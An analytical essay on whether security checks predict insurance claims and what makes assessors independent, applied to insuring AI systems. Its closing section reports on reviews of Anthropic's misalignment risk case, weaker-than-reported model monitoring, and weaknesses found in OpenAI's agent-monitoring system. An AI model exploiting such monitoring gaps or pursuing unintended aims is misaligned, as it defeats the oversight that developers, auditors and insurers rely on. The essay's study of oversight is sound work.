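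The result for hardening is striking but depends on the few companies that lacked it. Marsh McLennan does not give the number of companies in the study or any margins of error. If there were 1,000 companies, only 40 lacked hardening, and about 18 of those had an event. Allowing only for chance, the true ratio could then be from about 3.7 to 7.5. If there were 200 companies, only eight lacked hardening, and about four of those had an event. The analysts also selected the ten highest ratios from a long questionnaire, and the highest of many uncertain estimates are usually too high.

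Hardening is also less useful to an underwriter than its ratio suggests. Nearly every applicant has it, so a "yes" lowers the estimated event rate only from 9.6% to 8.1%, whereas a "yes" on administrator rights lowers it to 4.3%. The hardening question mainly helps an underwriter identify the few applicants to avoid.

The two results for fixing flaws suggest that some answers reflect how well a company is run more than how well a safeguard works. The target for high-severity flaws has a higher ratio than the target for critical flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous and fixing them quickly should prevent more attacks. Perhaps most companies fix critical flaws quickly, while only the best-organised ones also fix high-severity ones quickly. The analysts considered each safeguard separately, so the ratio for one may include the benefit of others that the same companies tend to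 have.

Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, was one of the three safeguards that most insurers asked about, but it did surprisingly badly. Companies that required it for remote logins had somewhat fewer events (a ratio of 1.25), but companies that required it for administrator accounts (0.85) or critical data (0.84) had slightly more. Companies that used it in all three places did better (1.44). Marsh McLennan concludes that the safeguard works only when companies apply it broadly, which makes sense because an attacker can look for the one login page that lacks it. But companies may also adopt multifactor authentication after an attack, and Marsh McLennan does not say whether each company answered the questionnaire before its event.

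Marsh McLennan's count of "events" in this study included both paid claims and notices to insurers that led to no insured loss. The number of events could therefore be much larger than the number of paid claims. In 2024, US insurers paid only about a quarter of the cyber claims they closed, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate. A safeguard that prevents many small incidents could have a high ratio but save an insurer little money.

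Marsh McLennan used its own data, and it sells insurance broking and security advice, so it benefits if companies believe that safeguards reduce claims. It announced the findings as a "direct link" between safeguards and lower risk, a stronger claim than the study's design supports. But it also published the poor results for multifactor authentication, a safeguard it had long recommended to clients.

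### Security ratings

The questionnaire study tested what companies said about themselves. A second study, Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, comes closer to testing checked evidence because it used data from Bitsight, a company that rates other companies' security. It compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not, and found 14 Bitsight measures that correlated with incidents.

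The correlations were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a weak correlation can be significant. For example, if a warning sign appeared at 22% of 5,000 companies that had incidents and at 20% of 5,000 that did not, the difference would be statistically significant, but an underwriter who relied on that sign would barely do better than one who ignored it. Bitsight also gained from a positive result, because it sells the ratings.

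Academic researchers have had less access to claims data. Two studies that Trout and colleagues cite used insurers' paperwork instead. Romanosky and three co-authors (2019) analysed policies filed with state regulators to find out what insurers asked and how they set prices. Rodney Adriko and Jason Nurse (2024) analysed application forms. These documents show what insurers consider important, but researchers need claims data to find out whether the insurers are right.

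The two Marsh McLennan studies give reasonable evidence that some security information predicts incidents, but much weaker evidence that any particular safeguard prevents them. An insurer can set a price using prediction alone. If companies that limit administrator rights have a third as many events, they deserve a lower premium even if the real reason is better management. But in that case, requiring the safeguard may not prevent incidents, because a badly run company that adopts it to get cover still has the same managers. Asking companies whether they have the safeguard may also stop predicting claims, since well-run and badly run companies would both say yes.

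### Differences between cyber insurers

If checking safeguards helps, insurers that do it well should have lower claims. Trout and colleagues argue that they do. They measure this by the loss ratio, meaning claims and legal defence costs as a share of premiums. The best-performing quarter of the 20 largest US cyber insurers had loss ratios averaging 29 percentage points below the market's over several years. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when there was a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that pricing matters, but conclude that selecting customers carefully, requiring safeguards and advising on how to prevent losses also had an effect.

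The way they form the groups makes a large gap almost inevitable. In the 2020 table published by NAIC (2021), the five lowest loss ratios average 27% and the five highest average 101%, which reproduces the 74-point gap. The "best" insurers are therefore whichever five had the lowest ratios that year. If twenty equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between the best five and the worst five would still be about 50 points.

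A better test is whether the same insurers do well repeatedly. The table uses NAIC figures for four of the years.

| Insurer | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 25% | 16% | 11% | 12% |
| Beazley | 48% | 39% | 18% | 9% |
| AXIS | 46% | 105% | 38% | 27% |
| Liberty Mutual | 30% | 95% | 74% | 71% |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 26% | −0.5% | 47% | 86% |
| AIG | 101% | 131% | 79% | 49% |

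Hartford was among the five lowest in all four years, which is unlikely to be luck. But Liberty Mutual went from the best group to the worst in a single year, as the 2021 figures from NAIC show, and Berkshire Hathaway had the lowest ratio in 2021 and the third highest in 2024. (A loss ratio can be negative if an insurer reduces its estimate of earlier claims.)

Sixteen insurers appear in the tables for both 2020 and 2021, and the correlation between their ratios in the two years is 0.49. For the 18 that appear in both NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024), which covers 2023, and the following year's report, the correlation is 0.10. It rises to 0.40 without Starr, which reported a ratio of 0.0% in 2023 and 96% in 2024. Starr ranked tenth by premium in 2023, and a table from Tokio Marine HCC (2024) shows that the insurer in that position had ranked 208th the year before, so Starr's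 2023 customers had probably had little time to make claims. These correlations mean that one year's ratio explains at most about a quarter of the variation in the next year's.

Some insurers seem consistently better than others, but this may be because they have different customers. Four of the five insurers with the lowest ratios in 2020 each collected less than $42 million in cyber premiums, while all five with the highest ratios collected more than $72 million. Small insurers can be lucky for several years, since one $10 million claim would have added 24 points to Liberty Mutual's ratio in 2020. Small insurers may also sell different policies. In 2024, a typical cyber add-on to another policy cost roughly $120, a main cyber policy about $2,500, and an excess policy, which pays only after another policy reaches its limit, about $15,000.

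Customer size affects claims too. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in Chubb's claims history, the cost of a claim stayed stable for small and medium-sized firms but rose considerably for larger ones. Hartford is best known for insuring small businesses, and an insurer of small firms could have done well in those years without checking any customer's safeguards.

Prices can also change a loss ratio while claims stay the same. An insurer that pays $600,000 in claims has a ratio of 60% if it collected $1 million in premiums, and 40% if it collected $1.5 million. From 2020 to 2023, total premiums at US cyber insurers rose by about 160% while the number of policies rose by only 9%, so the average premium became about 2.4 times as high. The market's loss ratio was 67% in 2020, according to figures from the broker Aon in *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops*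 (2022). By 2023 it fell to 41.6% (Tokio Marine HCC, 2025). Claims costs per policy must therefore have risen by roughly half. Insurers' results improved because they charged more, though better safeguards may have kept claims from rising further.

The opposite has happened since. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, found that the loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025 and that prices fell in early 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Claims by third parties also increased, so cheaper policies explain only part of the rise in the loss ratio.

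The widening gap in 2020 is weak evidence of skill for a similar reason. If one insurer has a ratio of 20% and another 73%, and claims at both rise by 40%, their ratios become 28% and 102%. The gap grows from 53 points to 74, even though neither insurer has improved relative to the other.

Some of the ratios may also be wrong or incomplete. Tokio Marine HCC thinks that the reported 2023 ratio of 35.5% for cyber cover sold within broader policies is too low, and that the final figure could exceed 50%. Trout and colleagues mention Beazley as a leading insurer that combines cover with help preventing losses. But Beazley's 2024 ratio of 9% covers only part of its American business, because the NAIC's figure leaves out policies that Beazley wrote through offshore companies. Beazley moved a block of that offshore business to the United States in 2025. At-Bay, which also monitors its customers'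 security, had a ratio of 56% in 2024, slightly above the simple average of 52% for the 20 largest insurers.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that underwriting and loss control caused the gap, and the 74-point figure greatly overstates what they could have achieved. Trout and colleagues also cite Gallagher Re's estimate that better risk selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%, which is a much more believable size for the effect.

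### Whether cyber insurers improve security

An insurer that is good at selecting safe customers doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. It can lower its own claims by rejecting badly protected companies, which then suffer the same attacks without insurance.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security. One sceptic is Kenneth Abraham, who predicted with Sharkey that AI cover would grow the way cyber insurance did. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), he and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers are much less able to act as regulators than many policy proposals assume.

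Competition is one reason for doubt, because an insurer that pays for research into which safeguards work bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the results. If it demands expensive safeguards when prices are falling, customers can switch to a less strict insurer. Insurers also have limited influence because their policies cover only 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured business, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Insurance may also encourage crime, since criminals can demand larger ransoms from victims whose insurers will help pay.

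Marsh McLennan's results partly support the sceptics. The firm says companies had typically relied on expert opinion rather than data to decide which safeguards mattered. Hardening had the highest ratio, but it was not among the three safeguards that insurers mentioned most. If insurers had been learning systematically from their claims, they might have noticed this earlier.

Cyber insurers did change what companies do. After ransomware attacks increased in 2019, Marsh McLennan identified 12 kinds of safeguard that companies needed, and those that lacked any of them risked being unable to buy cover. CSIS says that underwriters' requirements determined how companies handled security in practice. It also says that the market matured without the verification methods that would have let underwriters make companies reduce their risk, rather than only price it. Both statements can be true if underwriters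 persuaded companies to buy safeguards but couldn't tell whether the companies used them properly.

There is also some evidence about losses. Trout and colleagues cite an Allianz Commercial report on German businesses, in which losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured companies and by 250% across the economy. The gap is large, but the comparison comes from an insurer. Companies that buy cyber insurance may also have been more careful already, and insurers may have turned away the least careful ones.

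A carrier could test its influence more convincingly when it introduces a new requirement. Suppose it starts requiring multifactor authentication for policies that renew from January. Customers who renewed in December are exempt for almost another year but should otherwise be similar to those who renew in January. If the January customers had fewer claims over the following months, the requirement would be a likely cause. The carrier would have to count the customers who left because of the requirement, or it might mistake their departure for better security.

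Some customers leave their insurers, and they may be the safest ones. Cybersecurity Dive quotes AM Best as saying that organisations with strong security and few past losses increasingly insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own. AM Best's Fred Eslami points out in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that these organisations disappear from the NAIC's figures. As in the example of careful and careless travel companies, we would expect safer customers to leave if insurers did not reward good security enough. But large companies also use captives for other reasons, and AM Best gives no figure for how many have left.

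### What carries over to AI

The finding on multifactor authentication should also apply to AI systems. An underwriter needs to know where a safeguard applies as well as whether it exists. The travel company requires an employee to approve refunds above $500, but an attacker could still obtain 100 refunds of $400 if nobody limits the total. If the insurer asked only whether humans review refunds, the company would answer yes.

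AI insurers should also look for questions that get different answers from different applicants. If 96% of applicants say they test their agents, an underwriter learns little from another yes. The underwriter might learn more by asking whether the company retests its agent within a week of each model update, because fewer companies probably do that.

Insurers may take longer to learn which answers predict claims for AI than for cyber insurance. In Marsh McLennan's study, nearly one company in ten had an event within a year. If only 2% of AI policyholders have one, an insurer needs about five times as many policyholders to collect the same number of events. The evidence also goes out of date, even in cyber insurance. By the time Marsh McLennan published its results, newer products had superseded the device-security software in the study.

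External scans have no close equivalent for AI, because much of a company's AI use is internal. AI insurers may therefore depend on cooperation from the customer or the developer for much longer than cyber insurers did.

The concern about encouraging criminals applies to only some AI losses. Insurance could make the travel company a more attractive target for people who trick its agent into paying refunds. But insurance gives nobody a reason to make the agent misquote the baggage rules, although it might lead the company to take less care.

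Trout and colleagues think AI insurers will find it easier to share data than cyber insurers did, because a hallucination rate neither helps an attacker nor identifies a customer. Major cyber insurers formed their data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. The argument holds for ordinary errors, but data about successful red-team attacks could help criminals. Companies may also fear that a record of known errors will help someone sue them.

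If AI insurers do pool their records, the records should include each applicant's answers from before the policy began, the version of the system and its assessor's name. Marsh McLennan's questionnaire study used only companies' descriptions of themselves, so Marsh McLennan could not tell whether outside checks would have predicted insurance claims any better. Knowing the assessor, AI insurers could compare claims from companies that tested their own agents with claims from similar companies that used an outside laboratory.

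## What makes an assessor independent, and whether it changes results

Assessor independence has several parts, and an assessor can have some without the others. Even an outside laboratory may have little independence. Suppose the travel company picks a laboratory from a list of five, pays its fee, tells it to test only routine requests, and decides afterwards whether the underwriter sees the report. The laboratory's staff may be honest and skilled, but the travel company controls most of what the underwriter will learn.

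| Part | How an owner can use its control | What would limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Hire the most lenient one, or try several | The carrier or a third party makes the choice |
| Payment | Take next year's contract elsewhere after a bad report | A fixed fee from a shared fund |
| Scope and tests | Leave out disputed refunds | The assessor selects the cases |
| Access and publication | Withhold the logs, or suppress the report | A contract that gives the assessor both rights |
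| The assessor's other business | Buy consulting from the firm that grades the agent | A ban on selling other services to the same client |

Who chooses the assessor may matter more than who pays. A laboratory chosen by the travel company has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again, whoever pays. If the insurer assigns the laboratory, it gains little by pleasing the travel company, even if the travel company pays the bill.

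ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for bodies that inspect products, installations and processes, sets out three types in its 2012 edition:

- **Type A** bodies have no stake in what they inspect. They do not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain such items.
- **Type B** bodies are a separate part of a larger organisation, and inspect only for that organisation.
- **Type C** bodies belong to an organisation that makes or uses such items, but may also inspect for outsiders. They need not be a separate department, although the organisation must keep inspection duties apart from its other work.

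An unconnected laboratory that tested the travel company's agent might qualify as Type A, and a testing department inside the travel company as Type B. The vendor that tested its own agent for the travel company most resembles Type C. The types depend mainly on who owns the assessor and what other business it does. The travel company may still choose and pay a Type A body, although the standard forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results.

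Financial auditors in the United States follow stricter rules, which Congress tightened after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other services to Enron. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients bookkeeping, valuations, actuarial work and several other services. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years. An audit firm must wait a year before auditing a company whose new chief executive or finance chief came from the team that audited it.

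A listed company pays its auditor, but a committee of directors from outside its management hires the auditor. The company has to publish the audit opinion with its accounts, and it has to announce any change of auditor, along with any recent disagreements with the old one. A listed company therefore cannot easily try three auditors and show investors only the most favorable opinion, whereas an AI company can usually be this selective with safety assessments.

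### How false passes change the expected loss

For an insurer, the value of independence depends on how far it lowers the false-pass rate. Suppose 20% of the AI systems in a market are poor, with an expected yearly loss of $500,000 each, and 80% are good, with an expected yearly loss of $50,000. (The figures are invented.) Good systems pass an assessment 95% of the time, and poor ones pass with probability f. The average expected loss among systems that pass is

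(0.8 × 0.95 × 50,000 + 0.2 × f × 500,000) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × f) dollars.

| Assessment | Chance that a poor system passes | Expected loss after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $140,000 |
| One strict assessor | 10% | $61,500 |
| One lenient assessor | 70% | $120,000 |
| Three strict assessors, with one pass enough | 27% | $78,600 |

The carrier may not know whether its assessor is strict or lenient. If it prices for a strict assessor and the assessor is lenient, it undercharges by about $58,500 for each system that passes. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 would pass, and the carrier would lose about $53 million a year.

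In the last row, the owner may try three strict assessors and show the carrier one pass. A poor system fails all three with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so it gets at least one pass 27% of the time. This assumes that the three results are statistically independent for any one system. If all three assessors ran identical tests, a poor system that failed one would fail all three, and the owner would gain nothing by trying more than one.

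The carrier would set a very different price if it knew about the other attempts. If it learned that a system had passed one assessment and failed two, its expected loss would be about $453,000, because good systems rarely fail twice. Requiring owners to disclose every assessment they commission could therefore be worth more to the carrier than another test.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that independence changes results comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to obtain a yearly environmental audit from an approved private firm, which each plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and selected about half at random for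 new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- A separate team re-measured pollution at a random sample of plants soon after the auditors had visited.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they passed 52 of every 59 violators, a false-pass rate of 88%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness because careless errors would fall on both sides.

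Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

By the end of the experiment, plants under the new rules had also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This fall was modest, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. An insurer would value this effect as much as the honest reports, because an owner who cannot buy a pass for a poor system has a reason to improve it.

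Putting the Gujarat rates into the earlier formula gives a rough idea of what they could mean for an insurer. With a false-pass rate of 88%, a pass lowers the expected loss only from $140,000 to about $134,600, so the assessment is nearly worthless. If reform cut the false-pass rate by 80%, to about 18%, the expected loss after a pass would be about $70,000.

The experiment is strong evidence for the reforms as a whole, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and measured pollution themselves. It is much weaker evidence for any single reform, since the plants received them all together. An insurer cannot conclude that central payment would work without re-checks, or re-checks without central payment. Pollution audits are also easier to check than AI assessments, because a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. Two honest laboratories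 might grade the travel company's agent quite differently, so an insurer that re-tested an agent would find it harder to prove that the original assessor had lied.

### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

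Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, on average. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only for bonds likely to bring in larger fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

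Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds rules out some other explanations. If the economy had simply made bonds safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too. But a higher rating isn't necessarily a worse one. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974, and we can't tell from the comparison, because issuers were paying Moody's throughout. The best reason to think that payment influenced S&P's judgement is that the increase was concentrated among doubtful bonds and those more profitable for S&P.

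In this case, unlike in Gujarat, nobody needed to falsify a measurement. A rating involves judgement, so an agency can favour a client by resolving each doubtful point in the client's favour, and its analysts may sincerely believe the result. Many AI assessments leave similar room for judgement. An assessor of the travel company's agent must decide whether a vague answer about the baggage rules counts as a failure, and a test may contain hundreds of such answers.

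### Evidence that points the other way

Research on financial audits gives less support to the idea that financial ties bias results. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between how much auditors earned from other services and their willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. But Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that bought more of these services from their auditors showed more signs of managing their reported profits.

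Both results can be right. A warning that a company may fail is public, and if the auditor omits it and the company collapses, investors may sue. Accepting a slightly optimistic estimate of next year's bad debts is less likely to get the auditor into trouble. Fear of lawsuits and lost reputation can therefore protect the most important conclusions from bias. That protection is weaker for AI assessments, because outsiders have rarely sued assessors and have few ways to discover that an assessment was wrong.

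Replacing an assessor regularly has a drawback too. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, and found no evidence that it was more likely after a long relationship. New auditors may know too little about a client to notice that something is wrong. Dishonest companies may also change auditors more often, in which case the change doesn't cause the fraud.

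An assessor's skill matters as well as who pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them, and also when they had less training or had audited the same factory before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't, so this is weaker evidence about payment than an experiment would be.

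Some counter-evidence also comes from Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment on the state's own inspectors. The regulator doubled its inspections at some plants and assigned the additional visits at random, so inspectors could not choose where to go. The plants became only slightly more compliant. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the inspectors' usual visits, apparently because inspectors already knew which plants to suspect.

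Assigning assessors to systems at random, as in the audit experiment, prevents the owner from choosing a friendly one. But if the items to inspect are also chosen at random, assessors may be unable to use what they know about where problems are likely. In the travel company's case, someone other than the company would appoint the laboratory, and the laboratory's staff could concentrate on disputed refunds if they suspected a problem there.

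### AI Assurance Levels

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI assessors. The most detailed proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable AI is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They argue that insurers, investors and others cannot rely on public information, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They write that developers that grant deeper access today usually negotiate each contract individually, and can heavily influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

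They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The company as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
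| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, and the auditor can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A developer that set out to deceive its auditor might succeed at any assurance level now in use. An underwriter should therefore treat the findings of an AAL-1 report as dependent on the company's honesty, and give the report much less weight as evidence of that honesty.

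The levels can also help an underwriter interpret a broad claim. An underwriter learns little from an audit of one model before release about how securely the developer stores that model or how employees use more advanced models inside the company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover both. They also want each finding to specify the events, such as a change to the model, that would automatically end its validity.

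An auditor could have the depth of access that AAL-2 requires and still depend on the developer for most of its income, so Brundage and colleagues propose separate safeguards for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

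They are more tentative about payment. They call for alternatives to payment by the audited company to be "urgently explored", and devote an appendix to the risks of the practice and possible replacements. Their caution is understandable, because anyone else who pays will also have interests. An existing investor in a developer may want a favourable audit, while an insurer may prefer a harsh one that justifies a higher premium.

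People at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which all assess AI systems, and at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company contributed to the proposal. Their employers would gain if more developers bought audits. That is a reason to be cautious about their claim that the need is urgent, but not about the safeguards, most of which would make an auditor's job harder.

Brundage and colleagues name insurers among those who need reliable ways to verify a developer's claims. But they suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, while other outsiders receive a summary or a redacted version, which would leave insurers at a disadvantage. A carrier about to insure a developer for $50 million should ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

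### How many AI audits use an independent auditor

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on audits of how AI systems fit together with other software, people and working practices. For the travel company, such an audit would examine the agent together with its booking system and human reviewers, the combination that the carrier insures. The review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that qualified.

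A review of AI audits compared them with audits in aerospace, where the auditor is external and independent, follows a set standard, and tests the whole system if the risk comes from the whole system. The AI audits met only the requirement to look at whole systems, and the review had excluded any that didn't. Most lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half did not use the word "auditor", and developers took part in 47%. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

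Davis and colleagues also report that nearly 75% used an internal approach. This figure may be too high. They give it right after noting that only a quarter of the documents discuss explicit vendor involvement, and the two shares add up to almost exactly 100%. If they counted every audit without a vendor as internal, the figure includes any audits carried out by outside universities or consultancies.

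About two-thirds of the documents also propose a method instead of applying one, so the review describes what researchers propose more than what companies do. It relied on a search of academic databases in November 2024, before most insurers had begun selling explicit AI cover, and that search would have missed many commercial audits. The review is good evidence that the research literature gives insurers few examples of independent auditing to copy, but it cannot show what share of AI audits in 2026 are independent.

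Davis and colleagues attribute the shortage of outside auditors partly to access. Developers and managers do the auditing because they can reach the data and the model. Access can also limit what outsiders examine. In one audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, outside researchers examined only one product because obstacles to access kept them from including the company's other tools.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

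METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has reviewed several reports by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on the risks of Anthropic's own models. These reviews concern catastrophes, which are very different from the travel company's refunds, but they are among the few cases where outsiders can compare an assessor's conclusions with the terms it worked under.

In March 2026, METR (2026) separated the public from the non-public evidence for one such review, so readers could tell where they had to trust METR. Two months later, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. As in Gujarat, a critical assessment seems to have changed what the assessed party did, but the change here was to a document, and it is unknown whether the models became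 safer.

The clearest effect of non-public evidence came in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

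After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence had suggested, but they still agreed that the risk was low. The weaker monitoring would matter to an insurer because good monitoring might continue to protect a developer, whereas if the developer is safe because its models are weak, its next model could be much riskier.

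Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Reading what the developer had chosen not to publish was enough to change their opinion, which suggests that an underwriter should ask for the unpublished version before paying for an elaborate test.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. Suppose assessors find a serious problem in 40 reviews out of 100, and companies block half of those 40. Readers then see 80 reviews, and 20 of them report a problem, which is 25% instead of 40%. Outsiders can't correct for this unless they know how many reviews the companies blocked.

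Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on this review under older terms. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace but kept the authority to require some redactions.

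The first large assessment with this kind of access appeared in November and estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements, which differ for each aspect of independence.

| Part | METR's assessment from August to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Anthropic decided to admit METR |
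| Payment | METR took no fee, but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data |
| Scope and tests | Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities |
| Access and publication | METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, and Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Other ties | One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work |

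METR was therefore fairly independent financially, but much less independent in the scope of its assessment and in what it could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

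METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. A reader without the redacted evidence cannot narrow that range. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, as Bot Mutiny reports. Even an assessor that takes no money could therefore lose access by criticising a company.

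METR had access to extensive non-public data for another review it published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that was supposed to give early warning.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

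The criticism of METR's social ties is fair and has some support from factory audits, where familiar auditors report fewer violations. METR still published criticisms despite those ties, but it might have been harsher without them. The point about authority matters less to an insurer. A bank supervisor needs the power to give orders, but an insurer mainly needs reliable information and can act on a bad report by raising the premium or refusing cover. The dropped check is a greater concern for insurers, because an assessor who cannot finish the planned work cannot supply that information.

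### What independence costs

Independent assessment takes a lot of staff time. METR's assessment in the autumn took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. If one full-time person costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the assessment cost about $160,000, or 16 times the travel company's $10,000 premium. Split among 1,000 companies that use the same foundation model, that would be $160 each.

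The owner of a good system may be willing to pay more for a stricter assessor. In the false-pass example, expected losses are about $58,500 a year lower after a strict pass than after a lenient one, so the stricter assessor is worth hiring if the extra cost is less than that. But the owner benefits only if the carrier recognises the difference and lowers the premium. If the carrier treats all certificates alike, the owner will sensibly choose the cheapest.

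An independent assessor may also see less. Developers have reasons to keep outsiders away from information that a thief or a competitor could use, and they may trust a familiar consultant with more of it. Suppose an expert whom the owner chose, with full access to the logs and settings, passes 20% of poor systems. An independent laboratory with nothing but the public chat window passes 30%. The expected loss after a pass is then $72,500 with the owner's expert and about $82,900 with the independent laboratory, so the carrier does better with the expert. (Good systems pass 95% of the time in both cases.)

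The 20% is dangerous because the carrier cannot see it. If the expert becomes more lenient over the years to keep the client, the true rate could reach 70% before the carrier learns of it from claims. The independent laboratory's 30% comes mostly from what the laboratory doesn't know. The carrier can estimate that part from how much access the laboratory had, and reduce it by insisting on more access.

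Working inside a company can be worth the trouble for an assessor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting live systems, but METR had not verified this. An outsider who could only chat with the model would have been very unlikely to find them. Weaknesses found in any test are informative even if the assessor was not fully independent, because an assessor friendly to the company has no motive to invent them.

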